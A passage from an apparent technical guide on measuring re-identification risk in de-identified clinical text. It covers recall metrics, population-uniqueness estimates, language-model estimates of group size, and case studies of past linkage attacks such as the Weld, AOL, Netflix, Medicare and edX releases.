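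If we assume that missing a single direct identifier identifies the patient, a tool should be judged by its *all-or-nothing recall*, the share of documents in which it finds every instance. Suppose 100 documents contain a surname 250 times and the tool finds 230 of these, for an average recall of 92 percent. If the 20 misses fall in 20 different documents, all-or-nothing recall is 80 percent and a fifth of the patients are exposed. The gap can be much larger. On a standard set of hospital discharge summaries, a rule-based tool had an average recall of 80 percent for direct identifiers but an all-or-nothing recall of 19 percent.

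To combine several types of direct identifier, let w be the share of documents in which a type appears and r the tool's all-or-nothing recall for it. The chance that a document leaks that type is w(1 − r). The chance that it leaks at least one type is

1 − (1 − w₁(1 − r₁)) × (1 − w₂(1 − r₂)) × …

with one bracketed term per type. Suppose every summary contains names, for which r is 0.98, and half contain a record number, for which r is 0.96. The result is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4 percent.

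The rule for quasi-identifiers is different in that at least two must leak from the same document. If a document mentions each quasi-identifier m times and the tool's average recall for them is r, the chance that any given one leaks is 1 − rᵐ. The number of leaks then follows a binomial distribution. For a summary that mentions five quasi-identifiers once each, with a recall of 0.93, the chance of two or more leaks is about 4.2 percent.

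Realistic replacements reduce both figures. Scaiano and colleagues put the chance that an attacker recognises a leaked detail as real at 0.1, based on experiments by Carrell and colleagues. This lowers the figure for direct identifiers from 4 percent to 0.4 percent. The figure for quasi-identifiers falls much further, from 4.2 percent to about 0.05 percent, because the attacker has to recognise two of them. A certificate that relies on this reduction is therefore very sensitive to the 0.1 estimate. Scaiano and colleagues allow the reduction only when recall is at least 0.9 for direct identifiers and 0.7 for quasi-identifiers, because replacements don't hide leaked details well in a text that has many of them.

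If the release isn't public, they also multiply by the probability that someone attempts an attack, which raises the difficulties described in the previous section. Finally, they calculate a 95 percent confidence interval and compare its upper end with the threshold, so a tool tested on a small sample is less likely to pass.

On 120 documents from the University of Michigan, a conventional evaluation gave miss rates of 2.4 percent for direct identifiers and 12.4 percent for quasi-identifiers. The new method gave risks of 0.74 and 0.22 percent, and both passed.

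Some of the assumptions are cautious. For example, the method counts a leaked "James" as a success for the attacker, although the name identifies nobody in particular. But it counts only leaks of listed details, and the Michigan list didn't include occupations or diagnoses. If a tool correctly removed the veterinarian's county and season, the calculation would put her risk at zero. Scaiano and colleagues acknowledge that one quasi-identifier may be enough to identify someone with a very rare disease.

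One remedy is to combine recall with k, calculated from the details that remain. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* describes a drug-trial report whose anonymisers did this and compared the upper confidence limit with the 0.09 threshold.

Ford and colleagues extend the formula to text held in a locked research system by multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets access to the system. They conclude that the overall risk is close to zero. This adjustment doesn't apply to an agent's output, because the certifier is deciding whether to release it from the system.

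One can also start from an acceptable risk and calculate the recall a tool needs. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, did this for the search records that the European Commission wants Google to share with competitors. They put the lowest defensible recall for direct identifiers at 0.88 and recommended 0.976 to allow for errors in the data and in checking matches. They considered 0.88 achievable with current tools and 0.976 harder. Even at 0.976, some names would remain in the data. The researchers assumed that the tools would meet the requirement and did not test them.

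### When the answer key is incomplete

All these calculations assume that recall is known. To measure it, people try to mark every identifier in a sample of notes, so the tool's score depends on how well they mark them.

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested eight language models on 100 cancer notes from a Texas children's hospital, where trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best overall model had a recall of 96 percent, compared with 76 percent for a purpose-built Stanford system run without its usual list of patient details. Many of the model's misses were local names, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of a building. The prompt listed HIPAA's 18 categories and gave the model no reason to treat such local names as identifying. When the researchers added the missing categories to the prompt, the model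 caught 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed.

The models had also removed 414 passages that the annotators hadn't marked, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found all 49 identifying. They included operating room codes and hospital abbreviations, which the researchers regard as covered by Safe Harbor's catch-all. The researchers then corrected the answer key for the ten notes with the most disagreement. On those notes, the original prompt's recall fell from 0.972 to 0.847, although what the model had removed was unchanged. The more specific prompt scored 0.980 against the corrected key.

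The ten notes were a deliberately bad sample, so a hospital shouldn't expect a drop this large on average. The corrected key is probably incomplete too, because the experts considered only terms that a model had flagged. A detail that both the annotators and the models overlooked still wouldn't be counted as a miss. Before the certifier relies on a recall figure, someone who knows the hospital should read a sample of notes and look for local terms.

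The researchers also tried 14 setups that used several model calls, such as having one model remove identifiers and another audit the result. None beat a single call with the best prompt on the combined measure of recall and precision.

### Losing or changing medical facts

*TIDE 2.0* gives the usual argument for prioritizing recall, that a missed identifier exposes a patient while a false alarm removes a clinical word. The removed word may be a diagnosis, however. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 wrong redactions from each of several tools and had a computer scientist and a physician judge whether each had changed something medically relevant.

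In referral letters to rheumatologists, the share of wrong removals that damaged medical facts ranged from 3 percent to 18 percent, and the language model Llama 3.3 had the highest share. In hospital discharge summaries it ranged from 50 percent to 89 percent, and the highest share came from an older tool that combined a trained model with rules. Physicians rated at least two thirds of the relevant changes in every sample as serious. Llama probably damaged fewer medical facts in the letters overall, despite its higher share, because it wrongly removed 2,404 words while the other two tools wrongly removed more than 18,000 each.

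A language model that rewrites a whole note can change details unrelated to identity. Burkin's toolkit avoids this by asking the model only for a list of identifying passages. Ordinary code then makes the replacements and ignores any passage that isn't in the note. An agent that writes its own "anonymised" summary has no such check, so someone should compare the summary's medical content with the record.

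### What survives when the identifiers are gone

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) examined how much an attacker could learn from text after a tool had cleaned it. The study used patient descriptions from medical exam questions (MedQA) and real conversations with ChatGPT (WildChat). The simulated attacker knew three randomly chosen facts from each record, such as an unremarkable lung examination, worded differently from the original. A search program looked for the cleaned record that best matched the three facts. A language model then compared that record with the original, fact by fact.

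| Treatment | Correct record found, MedQA | Correct record found, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal information | 79% | 82% |
| Language model removes details, then paraphrases | 70% | 74% |
| Language model guesses personal traits, then removes the clues, three times | 54% | 65% |

After the Azure tool processed the exam cases, 74 percent of the information was still available to the attacker, compared with 85 percent for the untouched text. The tool had therefore removed very little of what the attacker could use. The attacker could get only 20 percent from the three facts alone, so most of the leak came from the cleaned records.

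Paraphrasing changed the wording much more than the content. By a conventional measure based on shared words, the paraphrased cases were well protected, but the attacker still found the right one 70 percent of the time. The language models were better at hiding obvious details than routine ones. When the attacker knew the last three facts in a case, which were often laboratory results, the success rate against paraphrasing rose to 80 percent. Differentially private rewriting, which a later section explains, protected the records much better but made the text far less useful.

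This attacker has an advantage, because the three facts come from the record itself and the record is certain to be in the collection. In that respect the attacker resembles a neighbour or colleague more than a stranger. The exam cases also don't describe real people. Matching facts to a record doesn't by itself reveal a name, although an attacker who learned the facts about a particular person already knows the name. Xin and colleagues present their results as a lower limit on what leaks, since a more capable attacker could do better.

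### A perfect score for the veterinarian

Suppose the hospital runs a Safe Harbor tool on the veterinarian's summary, and the tool has 100 percent recall on the listed identifiers. It generalises the county and the season but leaves her job, so anyone with a directory of the state's livestock vets can start narrowing down the names.

A better tool of the same kind wouldn't help, because it isn't designed to detect her job. Burkin's scoring follows Safe Harbor, so removing the job would lower a tool's precision. Developers who compete on such scores therefore have a reason to leave occupations in the text.

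*No Intruder, no Validity* (2021) argues that precision and recall cannot by themselves show that a text is anonymous, and the veterinarian example illustrates this. Recall measures agreement with a list of details prepared beforehand, but an attacker can use anything in the text. There is also no single agreed alternative. Ren, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *How do we measure privacy in text?*, found six different notions of privacy in 47 papers, so a certificate that includes a "privacy score" must define what the score measures.

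The hospital still has to delete her job or describe it more generally. Deleting it protects her most, but readers then can't tell how she caught a disease of sheep and cattle. "A woman in her forties who works with livestock" still explains the infection and could describe many more people. Whether that is enough people depends on how many such women live in the state and how many had Q fever that year, which no detection tool can determine.

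## Estimating how many people fit a description

The hospital can count how many of its own patients are women in their forties who work with livestock. But for a reader who doesn't know who the patients were, k is the number of such women in the whole state. The hospital has no list of those women, so the certifier has to estimate k.

### Unique in a file, unique in the population

A record is *sample unique* if no other record in the released file shares its identifying details, and *population unique* if nobody else in the population has those details. The 25-year-old man in the HHS example was sample unique but not population unique, because four other men of his age lived in the region. Someone who is unique in the population is unique in every file that includes them, but someone who is unique in a file covering only a small part of the population often shares their details with people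 outside the file.

Skinner and Shlomo (2008), in *Assessing Identification Risk in Survey Microdata using Log-linear Models*, measured how often people who are unique in a sample are also unique in the population. They drew a 1 percent sample from the UK's 2001 census records for a region of 944,793 people and compared people on six details: area, sex, age, marital status, ethnicity and economic activity. The sample contained 2,304 unique people, of whom 159, about 7 percent, were also unique in the region. An attacker who knew these details for everyone in the region, and guessed at random whenever several people fitted, would have named about 356 of the 2,304 correctly. When they added religion as a seventh detail, the number of people in a 1 percent sample who were unique in the region rose to 311.

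Data holders sometimes use this gap as a defence. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, imagine an employer who finds exactly one record matching an employee in an insurer's file of 1,000 customers. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of its 99,000 other customers. The strength of that reply depends on how many of those customers also fit the record.

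When an agent summarizes one patient, the "file" contains only that person, who is unique in it whatever the summary says. Sample uniqueness therefore can't help the certifier assess the risk of identification.

### What census tables can count

If a census table covers exactly the details in the text, the certifier can look up k. The best-known US calculations of this kind use birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimated that 87 percent of Americans were likely to be unique on these three details in 1990. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) put the figure at 61 percent for 1990 and 63 percent for 2000.

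Both started from census counts by age and ZIP code. These counts don't include the day of birth, so each had to estimate how birth dates were distributed among people of similar age. Sweeney compared the number of people in an age group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex, which is 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 for ages 19 to 24. If at most 4,380 people of that age lived in a ZIP code, the method counted all of them as likely to be unique; otherwise it counted none.

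But some people share a combination even when there are more combinations than people. Golle assumed that births fall at random through the year and calculated how many people would share a birth date by chance. In a ZIP code with 4,000 residents aged 19 to 24, Sweeney's rule counts all 4,000 as unique because there are 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex. If their birth dates and sexes are random, each resident has a (1 − 1/4,380)^3,999 chance of sharing a combination with nobody, which is about 40 percent, so only about 1,600 are unique.

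Without the details of Sweeney's method, Golle could not explain the gap, but suspected that it came from the way the 1990 census tabulated ZIP codes. The rule in Sweeney's paper probably explains much of it. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from a project Sweeney leads, now describes the figure as "at most 87 percent".

For someone editing a text, it is more useful to know how fast uniqueness falls as the details get vaguer. These are Golle's figures for 2000, with sex known in every case:

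| Birth detail | Unique within ZIP code | Unique within county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

People who aren't unique can still be at risk if few others share their description. With sex, county and full birth date, only 14.8 percent of people were unique, but 43.6 percent belonged to a group of five or fewer, well below a k of 11.

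### Models for combinations that no table covers

No census bureau publishes a table that breaks down the whole population by age, town, occupation, ethnicity and marital status together, because many cells would describe only one person. Statisticians instead use a sample to estimate how many people are in each cell.

A *log-linear model* expresses the logarithm of the expected count in a cell as a sum of terms. The simplest version has one term for each detail. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying frequencies, so this version multiplies the share of people who are women by the share who are widowed and the share who farm, as if the three were independent. Extra terms for pairs of details correct for links between them, such as widows tending to be old, and further terms can cover three details at a time.

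Because Skinner and Shlomo had the whole region's records, they could compare each version's estimates with the truth:

| Terms in the model | Population uniques (true number 159) | Correct matches (true number 356) |
|---|---|---|
| Single details only | 387 | 701 |
| Five chosen pairs | 149 | 337 |
| All pairs | 105 | 280 |
| All triples | 1 | 42 |

The simplest model estimated more than twice the actual number of people at greatest risk, while the most complex one fitted chance patterns in the sample and missed nearly all of them. Skinner and Shlomo devised a test for choosing a model in between. The test detects models that are too simple better than it detects models that are too complex.

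The chosen model estimated the totals almost correctly but was less reliable about individuals. It gave a risk below 0.1 to 26 of the 261 sample uniques whose true risk was at least 0.5. An agency releasing a whole file may be able to accept these errors, but someone certifying a single summary needs a reliable estimate for the individual.

The sample also has to represent the population. Li, Li and Krenzke (2026), in *Issues in Estimating Reidentification Risk Using Log-Linear Models in Complex Survey Samples*, drew 1,000 samples from a survey of people with doctorates. With evenly drawn samples, the simplest model again overestimated, averaging 69 uniques when the true number was 33. When some groups were more likely to be sampled than others, a model that underestimated the risk could pass the test used to choose a model. They advise against the method when the analyst lacks the information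 to correct for uneven sampling. A hospital's patients are a very uneven sample of a state, so the certifier should take frequencies from a census or a general survey rather than the hospital's own files.

For one person, all the calculation needs is m, the number of *other* people expected to fit the description. Skinner and Shlomo assume that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The chance that nobody else fits is then e^−m. If one other person fits, a random guess is right half the time, if two fit, a third of the time, and so on. Averaging over all these cases, the chance of naming the right person is

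(1 − e^−m) / m

This replaces 1/k when k is uncertain. Simply dividing 1 by the average group size, 1 + m, gives too low a risk.

Rocher and colleagues estimate the same quantity with a different model, a Gaussian copula. They first fit it to how common each value of each detail is, and then to how strongly each pair of details is correlated. The fitted model gives a probability for any combination of details, including combinations that never occur in the sample. When they trained it on 1 percent samples of US census data, about 5 percent of the people with an estimated probability of being unique above 95 percent were not unique.

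They also applied the model to William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts whose hospital record Sweeney had identified from his birth date, sex and ZIP code. They estimated a 58 percent chance that Weld was unique and a 77 percent chance that Sweeney had found the right record. The formula above gives the same answer, because e^−m is 0.58 when m is about 0.54. If the record had also included Weld's number of children, which was five, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8 percent.

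*Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* uses copulas differently, to generate an artificial population. The method then draws a sample from that population and calculates how often a match between a sample record and a population record would be correct.

### The 99.98 percent figure

Rocher and colleagues used a model to estimate that 99.98 percent of people *in Massachusetts* would be *unique* on 15 demographic attributes. In their paper's abstract, they make the broader claim that 15 such attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset.

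Generalizing from Massachusetts to the whole country is probably the smaller problem. To exploit a unique combination, an attacker has to know all 15 facts about the target, in the same categories the file uses. Li and colleagues have estimated this risk for several US government surveys. They limit the number of details in their estimates because including too many overstates what an attacker knows. They used eight for the public file on people with doctorates.

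An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly objects that an earlier study of credit card records by de Montjoye and others treated being unique as being re-identified. The study found that four purchases were enough to make 90 percent of customers unique. In *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”*, de Montjoye and Pentland (2021) answer other critics of the study by arguing that a textbook example of successful anonymisation doesn't show that large, detailed data sets can be made anonymous and stay useful.

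The objection is valid for the headline number, which a certifier shouldn't quote as a rate of identification. It doesn't apply to the paper's other finding, that an attacker who knows the details can often be confident of a match even when the file is a small sample. Prose also gives the attacker more to choose from, since a discharge summary can contain dozens of revealing details and the attacker needs to know only a few.

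### The veterinarian in numbers

All the frequencies in this example are illustrative. Suppose half of the county's 60,000 residents are women, 6.5 percent of those women are in the veterinarian's age band of 40 to 44, and one in 10,000 women of that age is a large-animal veterinarian. The expected number of others who fit is

60,000 × 0.5 × 0.065 × 1/10,000 = 0.195

The chance that nobody else fits is e^−0.195, or about 0.82. The risk is (1 − e^−0.195)/0.195, or about 0.91, roughly ten times the 0.09 threshold.

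The one-in-10,000 figure is the weakest number here. A certifier can avoid it by consulting the state's register of veterinarians and counting the women of about the right age who treat livestock in that county. Counting is better than estimating where a public list exists, and an attacker can count from the same list.

Suppose the hospital changes the description to "a woman in her forties who works with animals" and names only the state, which has 6 million people. Half are women, 12.5 percent of the women are in their forties, and one in 500 of those women works with animals. About 750 people fit, and the risk is 0.0013.

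The summary also mentions Q fever. If one person in 100,000 gets it each year, multiplying again leaves 0.0075 others and a risk of 0.996. But people catch Q fever from animals, so the rate for the general population is too low for people who work with them. If the disease is a hundred times as common in that group, one in 1,000 gets it, 0.75 others remain, and the risk is about 0.70.

| Details counted | Others expected to fit | Risk |
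|---|---|---|
| Woman 40–44, large-animal veterinarian, county | 0.195 | 0.91 |
| Woman in her forties, works with animals, state | 750 | 0.0013 |
| The same, with Q fever treated as unrelated to work | 0.0075 | 0.996 |
| The same, with Q fever a hundred times as common at work | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Ignoring the link between job and disease made the estimated number of others a hundred times too small. Here the mistake overstates the risk, as it did in the tests by Skinner and Shlomo and by Li and colleagues, but it can also understate it. Suppose 5 percent of a town of 60,000 are widowed and 1 percent are 20 years old. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 30 widowed 20-year-olds, but there may be only one, since people rarely lose a spouse so young. A certifier who relied on the estimate would approve a description that fits a single person.

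The choice between 0.0013 and 0.70 depends on whether an attacker could find out who had Q fever. A stranger with a list of the state's roughly 750 animal workers can't check who was ill, so the diagnosis is something the stranger might learn about the veterinarian but can't use to find her. A client who knows why she cancelled appointments can use the diagnosis to recognise her, and then learns whatever else the summary says about her treatment. Under HIPAA, the figure that applies depends on whether the diagnosis is "reasonably available", so a certificate should give both figures and say which one it relies on.

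Even 0.0013 is too low. It assumes that a stranger would guess at random among the people who fit, but one who knows how people catch Q fever will try farm workers before dog groomers. It also assumes that the reader can't tell which part of the state the patient comes from. If the report names the hospital and nearly all the hospital's patients live in the one county, only about 7.5 others fit, and the risk is 0.13 before anyone considers the diagnosis. Replacing the county with the state protects the patient only if the rest of the document doesn't reveal the county.

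### Details that nobody has counted

This arithmetic was possible because the description had few details and each had at least a plausible frequency. Census tables give frequencies for age and sex, and health statistics give them for diseases, but no agency records how many people have spent a fortnight on lambing calls. The certifier can replace the phrase with something countable, such as "works with sheep", but this discards the detail that a local reader would recognise. Two careful certifiers could also choose different replacements and reach very different values of k.

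Details that the certifier fails to list cause a worse problem. Suppose the generalised summary also says that the patient was worried about missing a sheepdog trial, and the certifier treats this as harmless. If one in 500 women who work with animals competes in such trials, the estimated number of other women who fit the description falls from 750 to 1.5. The risk rises from 0.0013 to 0.52, but the certifier would still report 0.0013.

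Even with perfect frequencies, an estimate based on a list of details is an upper limit on k, because any further detail can only reduce the number of people who fit.

### Asking a language model for k

Language models have learned many population statistics and can attempt an estimate for details that no table covers. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such estimates are. The models used Reddit posts and ChatGPT conversations to estimate how many people worldwide fitted what the writer had disclosed. Human annotators produced the reference answers by looking up a statistic for each detail and combining them. The annotators' method was off by 22 percent on average when tested on 100 groups whose size was known from official records.

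When a model estimated a number by reasoning alone, it often made the Q fever mistake of ignoring links between traits. For a writer who was autistic and had social anxiety, OpenAI's o3-mini used a 10 percent rate of social anxiety, although the rate among autistic people is about 50 percent. About a quarter of the errors the researchers analysed were of this kind. Others came from not noticing that a detail was unique. For example, one post named the writer's business, and the model assumed that one person in 10,000 had a business of that name.

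In Zheng and colleagues' method, BRANCH, the model puts the details in order and decides which depend on which. It then turns each detail into a question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are mothers. It answers the questions separately and multiplies the answers. Asking about technology workers rather than all residents makes the same correction as using the rate of Q fever among animal workers instead of the general rate.

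With BRANCH, o3-mini's estimates were within a factor of five of the true k 73 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. An estimate of 50 meets this standard if the true k is anywhere from 10 to 250, so an estimate can meet it and still be on the wrong side of a threshold of 11.

Overestimating k is the most serious error for a certifier because it makes a text look safer than it is. Across o3-mini and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, step-by-step reasoning seriously overestimated k in 28 percent of cases. In the example the researchers highlight, the estimate was 2,500,000 and the true k was 1. BRANCH reduced the rate to 12 percent and made the errors much smaller, but that rate is still too high for BRANCH alone to support a certificate.

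Repeating the estimate helps show when it is unreliable. The researchers ran BRANCH five times on each Reddit test post with GPT-4o and averaged the results. The average was right 86 percent of the time when the five estimates varied less than usual, and 49 percent of the time when they varied more. A certifier could send the cases with more variation to a human reviewer, though about one in seven of the remaining estimates would still be wrong.

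These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better, especially if they could search for statistics instead of recalling them. But Zheng and colleagues gave every model a list of the details in each text so that mistakes in finding them wouldn't affect the results. The error rates therefore don't include the sheepdog problem. A certifier who has a model both find the details and estimate k should expect more errors than the study reports, and most of the additional errors will be overestimates of k.

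A certifier can avoid relying on a list by giving the whole text to a simulated attacker and counting the people the attacker can't rule out. The attacker may use the sheepdog trial even if the certifier never thought to list it. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, using a method that a later section explains.

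## Testing with human linkage attacks

Data holders can find out what a list of identifying details has missed by asking people to try to put names to the data. Statistical offices have commissioned such attacks before releasing data, and researchers and journalists have carried out others after release, usually without being asked. Almost all of these attacks were on tables and databases, so anyone certifying prose has to judge how far the results apply to it.

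### How a linkage attack proceeds

An attacker can start from a person, such as a neighbour or a politician, gather what is publicly known about them, and look for a record that fits. Another approach is to pick a record that looks unusual and search for the person it describes. Either way, the attacker keeps comparing details until few candidates remain. With the veterinarian's summary, a stranger would probably start from the text and search the websites of veterinary practices, while a client would start from her cancelled appointments.

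At this point the attacker has only a *suspected match*. It becomes a *verified match* when the person, or someone who holds the true names, confirms it. Many suspected matches are wrong because records contain errors, people move house, and the source with names is incomplete. If a list of residents omits one man who shares the target's details, a match that looks unique has only a 50% chance of being right. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) calls this problem "the myth of the perfect population register".

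### How statistical offices run a test

British statisticians began commissioning attacks partly because of a court case. In 2005 a campaign group, the ProLife Alliance, asked the Department of Health for detailed abortion statistics. The department withheld the counts below ten, but the High Court eventually ruled that the figures were not personal data. The department lost largely because it had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the women, according to *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013). The Information Commissioner's Office cited the case when it recommended motivated intruder tests.

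The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran such a test on 89 tables from the 2011 census before publishing them. It recruited 18 intruders, nearly all from its own staff, because anyone who saw the unpublished data needed security clearance. Each intruder received tables for an area of their choice, a separate laptop with internet access, up to £50 for paid searches, and about three and a half hours. They recorded the name and address of anyone they thought they had identified, the table cell they relied on, and how confident they were. ONS then traced each cell to the scanned census form and compared the names.

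The intruders made more than 50 claims. All those made with less than 20 percent confidence were wrong. Accuracy rose with confidence and reached 67 percent for claims that an intruder was "fairly sure" of, but it fell to 47 percent for claims made with at least 80 percent confidence. The drop may be due to chance, since there were few claims at each level.

Even the claims intruders were most confident about were wrong about half the time, partly because ONS had swapped some households between areas before making the tables. Intruders were correct in about 61 percent of claims to have found themselves or their family, and 36 percent of claims to have found a neighbour. All but one of the claims concerned someone the intruder knew. The only claim that linked a table to a person found on the internet was wrong.

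ONS also commissioned an attack on two household surveys, which Elliot, Mackey and colleagues (2016) carried out and reported in *End User Licence to Open Government Data?* They received 50 names and addresses from one survey and 50 addresses from the other, so they knew that their targets had taken part. They spent about half a day on each, searching people-finder sites, property sites and social media, and also bought a marketing company's data on the 100 households. In the survey for which they had names, they correctly matched six of the 50 people using openly available information and 14 after adding the marketing data. ONS verified the matches. Across both surveys, 91 percent of the matches in which they had high confidence were correct, so they could usually tell when they had succeeded.

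The attackers matched records by hand because this worked better than software. In one case, web sources gave conflicting ages for a man but seemed reliable about his spouse's age. The attackers searched the survey for couples that included someone of the spouse's age, found only one plausible pair, and checked it against what else they knew. Prose suits this kind of search because a reader can follow up any phrase that looks promising.

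Under the US government security control *SI-19(8) Motivated Intruder*, reproduced on myctrl.tools, a test should specify the intruders' inside knowledge, skills, data, money and computing power. Inside knowledge matters most for an agent's text. A team of strangers can't show whether the veterinarian's clients would recognise her, so the certifier should recruit some intruders from the county. If the hospital's own intruders identify someone, the text becomes protected again, so the hospital needs a plan for handling it before the test begins.

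### Governor Weld's hospital record

In May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony and spent a night in hospital. The state's Group Insurance Commission gave researchers records on about 135,000 patients after removing names and addresses, but left in each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived. Six voters on the list shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those three lived in his ZIP code.

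Barth-Jones found that the voter list covered only about 55 percent of the city's residents, so another man with Weld's birth date could have lived in the same ZIP code without being registered to vote. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or about 62 percent, close to the 58 percent that Rocher and colleagues later estimated with their model.

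Press coverage removed the doubt, because newspapers had reported when Weld entered hospital, which tests he had and what the doctors diagnosed, all of which the insurance record would contain. Barth-Jones concludes that the voter list was neither necessary nor sufficient to identify Weld. He finds this reassuring, because few patients' hospital stays are covered on television and Safe Harbor now removes full birth dates, admission dates and five-digit ZIP codes.

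The evidence from linkage attacks is less reassuring for prose, because a patient summary consists largely of events, which newspapers report and neighbours remember. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney searched Washington State's hospital data for 81 people whose hospital visits had been in the news, and found a matching record for 35 of them. A later review of attacks counted eight of the 35 as verified, though the other 27 may also have been correct. The state restricted the data after her study. *Risks to Patient Privacy* describes a similar attack in Maine, which matched 69 of 244 people. Redacting the data to the Safe Harbor standard reduced the number to eight, but gave those eight people no added protection.

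### AOL's searches and Netflix's ratings

In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of more than 650,000 users for research. It replaced each user's name with a number but left the searches unchanged. *New York Times* reporters identified user 4417749 from her searches and confirmed her identity with her. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues note in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011) that her searches included her town and her own name.

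AOL had treated the account name as the identifier and overlooked the text of the searches. The user numbers made this worse because they let the reporters read all of one woman's searches together. An agent's queries to a search engine carry the same risk. Each query about the veterinarian may be vague, but a search company can combine them if it can tell they came from one session.

Netflix made a different mistake the same year, when it published film ratings from about half a million subscribers for a programming contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov compared the ratings with reviews that about 50 people had posted on a public film website. They reported two matches, which they did not verify. Their better-known finding, as Elliot and colleagues summarise it, is that eight ratings were enough to single out 99 percent of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the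 dates were up to 14 days off.

Netflix had altered some ratings and dates, but apparently very few. It overlooked a quasi-identifier that doesn't appear on any list of demographic details, the combination of films a person had watched. Like the sheepdog trial in the veterinarian's summary, a film rating looks harmless but can help identify someone if the same fact appears elsewhere next to their name.

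### Australia's Medicare records

In August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published online about 30 years of billing records for roughly a tenth of the population from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had encrypted the numbers that identified patients and doctors, and left some details out of its description of the method. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne worked out the missing details from the data and decrypted the doctors' numbers. The department withdrew the file in September but couldn't recall the copies already downloaded.

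In 2017 the three researchers reported that an attacker could find patients without decrypting anything, because a few known dates, such as those of an operation or a child's birth, could single out a record. For several well-known Australians, they found a single record that matched public information about the person. These matches were only suspected, because someone outside the one-tenth sample could have matched the same information.

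The department had relied on secrecy when it needed a test. Secrecy isn't always a mistake. ONS also withheld some details of its household swapping, but it had people attack the tables before publishing them.

### The edX file that experts approved

Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, chose a file that experts had approved, because people who defend de-identification often say that no expert would have approved the files above. The file held records on 476,532 students of edX, an online teaching platform run by Harvard and MIT. Professors with privacy expertise oversaw the de-identification, the universities' lawyers guided it, and the team documented a "low probability" of re-identification.

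The team required each student's record to match at least four others on each of 17 sets of details, so that k was at least 5. One set was the list of courses the student had enrolled in. Each of the other 16 covered a single course and included the student's gender, birth year, country and number of forum posts in that course. Every detail was potentially public, but the team never checked all the sets together, and 33,925 students were unique on the full combination. Many records had missing values, so some of these students might have matched others if the data had been complete. Cohen found that 9,125 students were unique whatever the missing values were.

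The file also failed one of the team's own checks. After grouping students by their lists of courses, the team deleted some records to pass the other checks. The deletions broke up groups that had already passed and left 245 students each with a list of courses that nobody else had. A certifier who edits a text after measuring its risk can make the same mistake, so the certifier has to measure the risk again after the last edit.

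To show that outsiders could exploit this, Cohen paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruiting service and looked for 135 of the most distinctive students by the course certificates on their profiles. He found three, all of whom had also enrolled in a course that they didn't finish, which their profiles wouldn't normally show. An ethics board had told him not to contact the students, so the matches remain unverified, though he estimates they are 90 to 95 percent likely to be correct. He chose the 135 because they were easy targets, so the rate of three in 135 can't be applied to the whole file.

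A finding of low risk goes out of date because the expert can check only the sources that exist at the time of the test. On LinkedIn, for example, students can add certificates to their profiles for years after a data release, and each one gives an attacker another detail to match.

According to Cohen, the edX work arguably met HIPAA's standard for expert determination. This is debatable, because the team was following an education privacy law, and a "low" risk is a weaker standard than the "very small" risk HIPAA requires. Still, the team's process looked much like the one a hospital would follow, and its main error was to measure k on too few attributes at a time.

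### Tests of data treated to the HIPAA standard

The strongest evidence that de-identification works is a test that HHS commissioned. Peter Kwok, Deborah Lafky and colleagues took about 15,000 admission records from a regional hospital, redacted under Safe Harbor, and tried to match them to a marketing file of 30,000 records. They suspected 20 matches and, on checking, found that two were correct, or 0.013 percent of the admission records.

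This result is central to the review by El Emam and colleagues, who screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 actual attacks, 11 of them by researchers. The average success rate was 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 48 percent), and for health data it was 34 percent (0 to 74 percent). These averages come mostly from small demonstrations on poorly protected data. The data holder had followed an existing standard in only two of the 14 attacks, and of those two, only the HHS test involved health data. The reviewers conclude that the evidence is too limited to establish how well de-identification works.

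*Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company that anonymises health data. Ford and colleagues point out that none of the review's six attacks on health data involved clinical text, which is a more serious limitation for a certifier of prose.

Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues (2017), in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, got a very different result with data redacted to the same standard. HIPAA didn't cover the data, which came from a study of pollution in 50 Californian homes. Some of the researchers attacked the data, while others, who held the participants' names, scored the answers.

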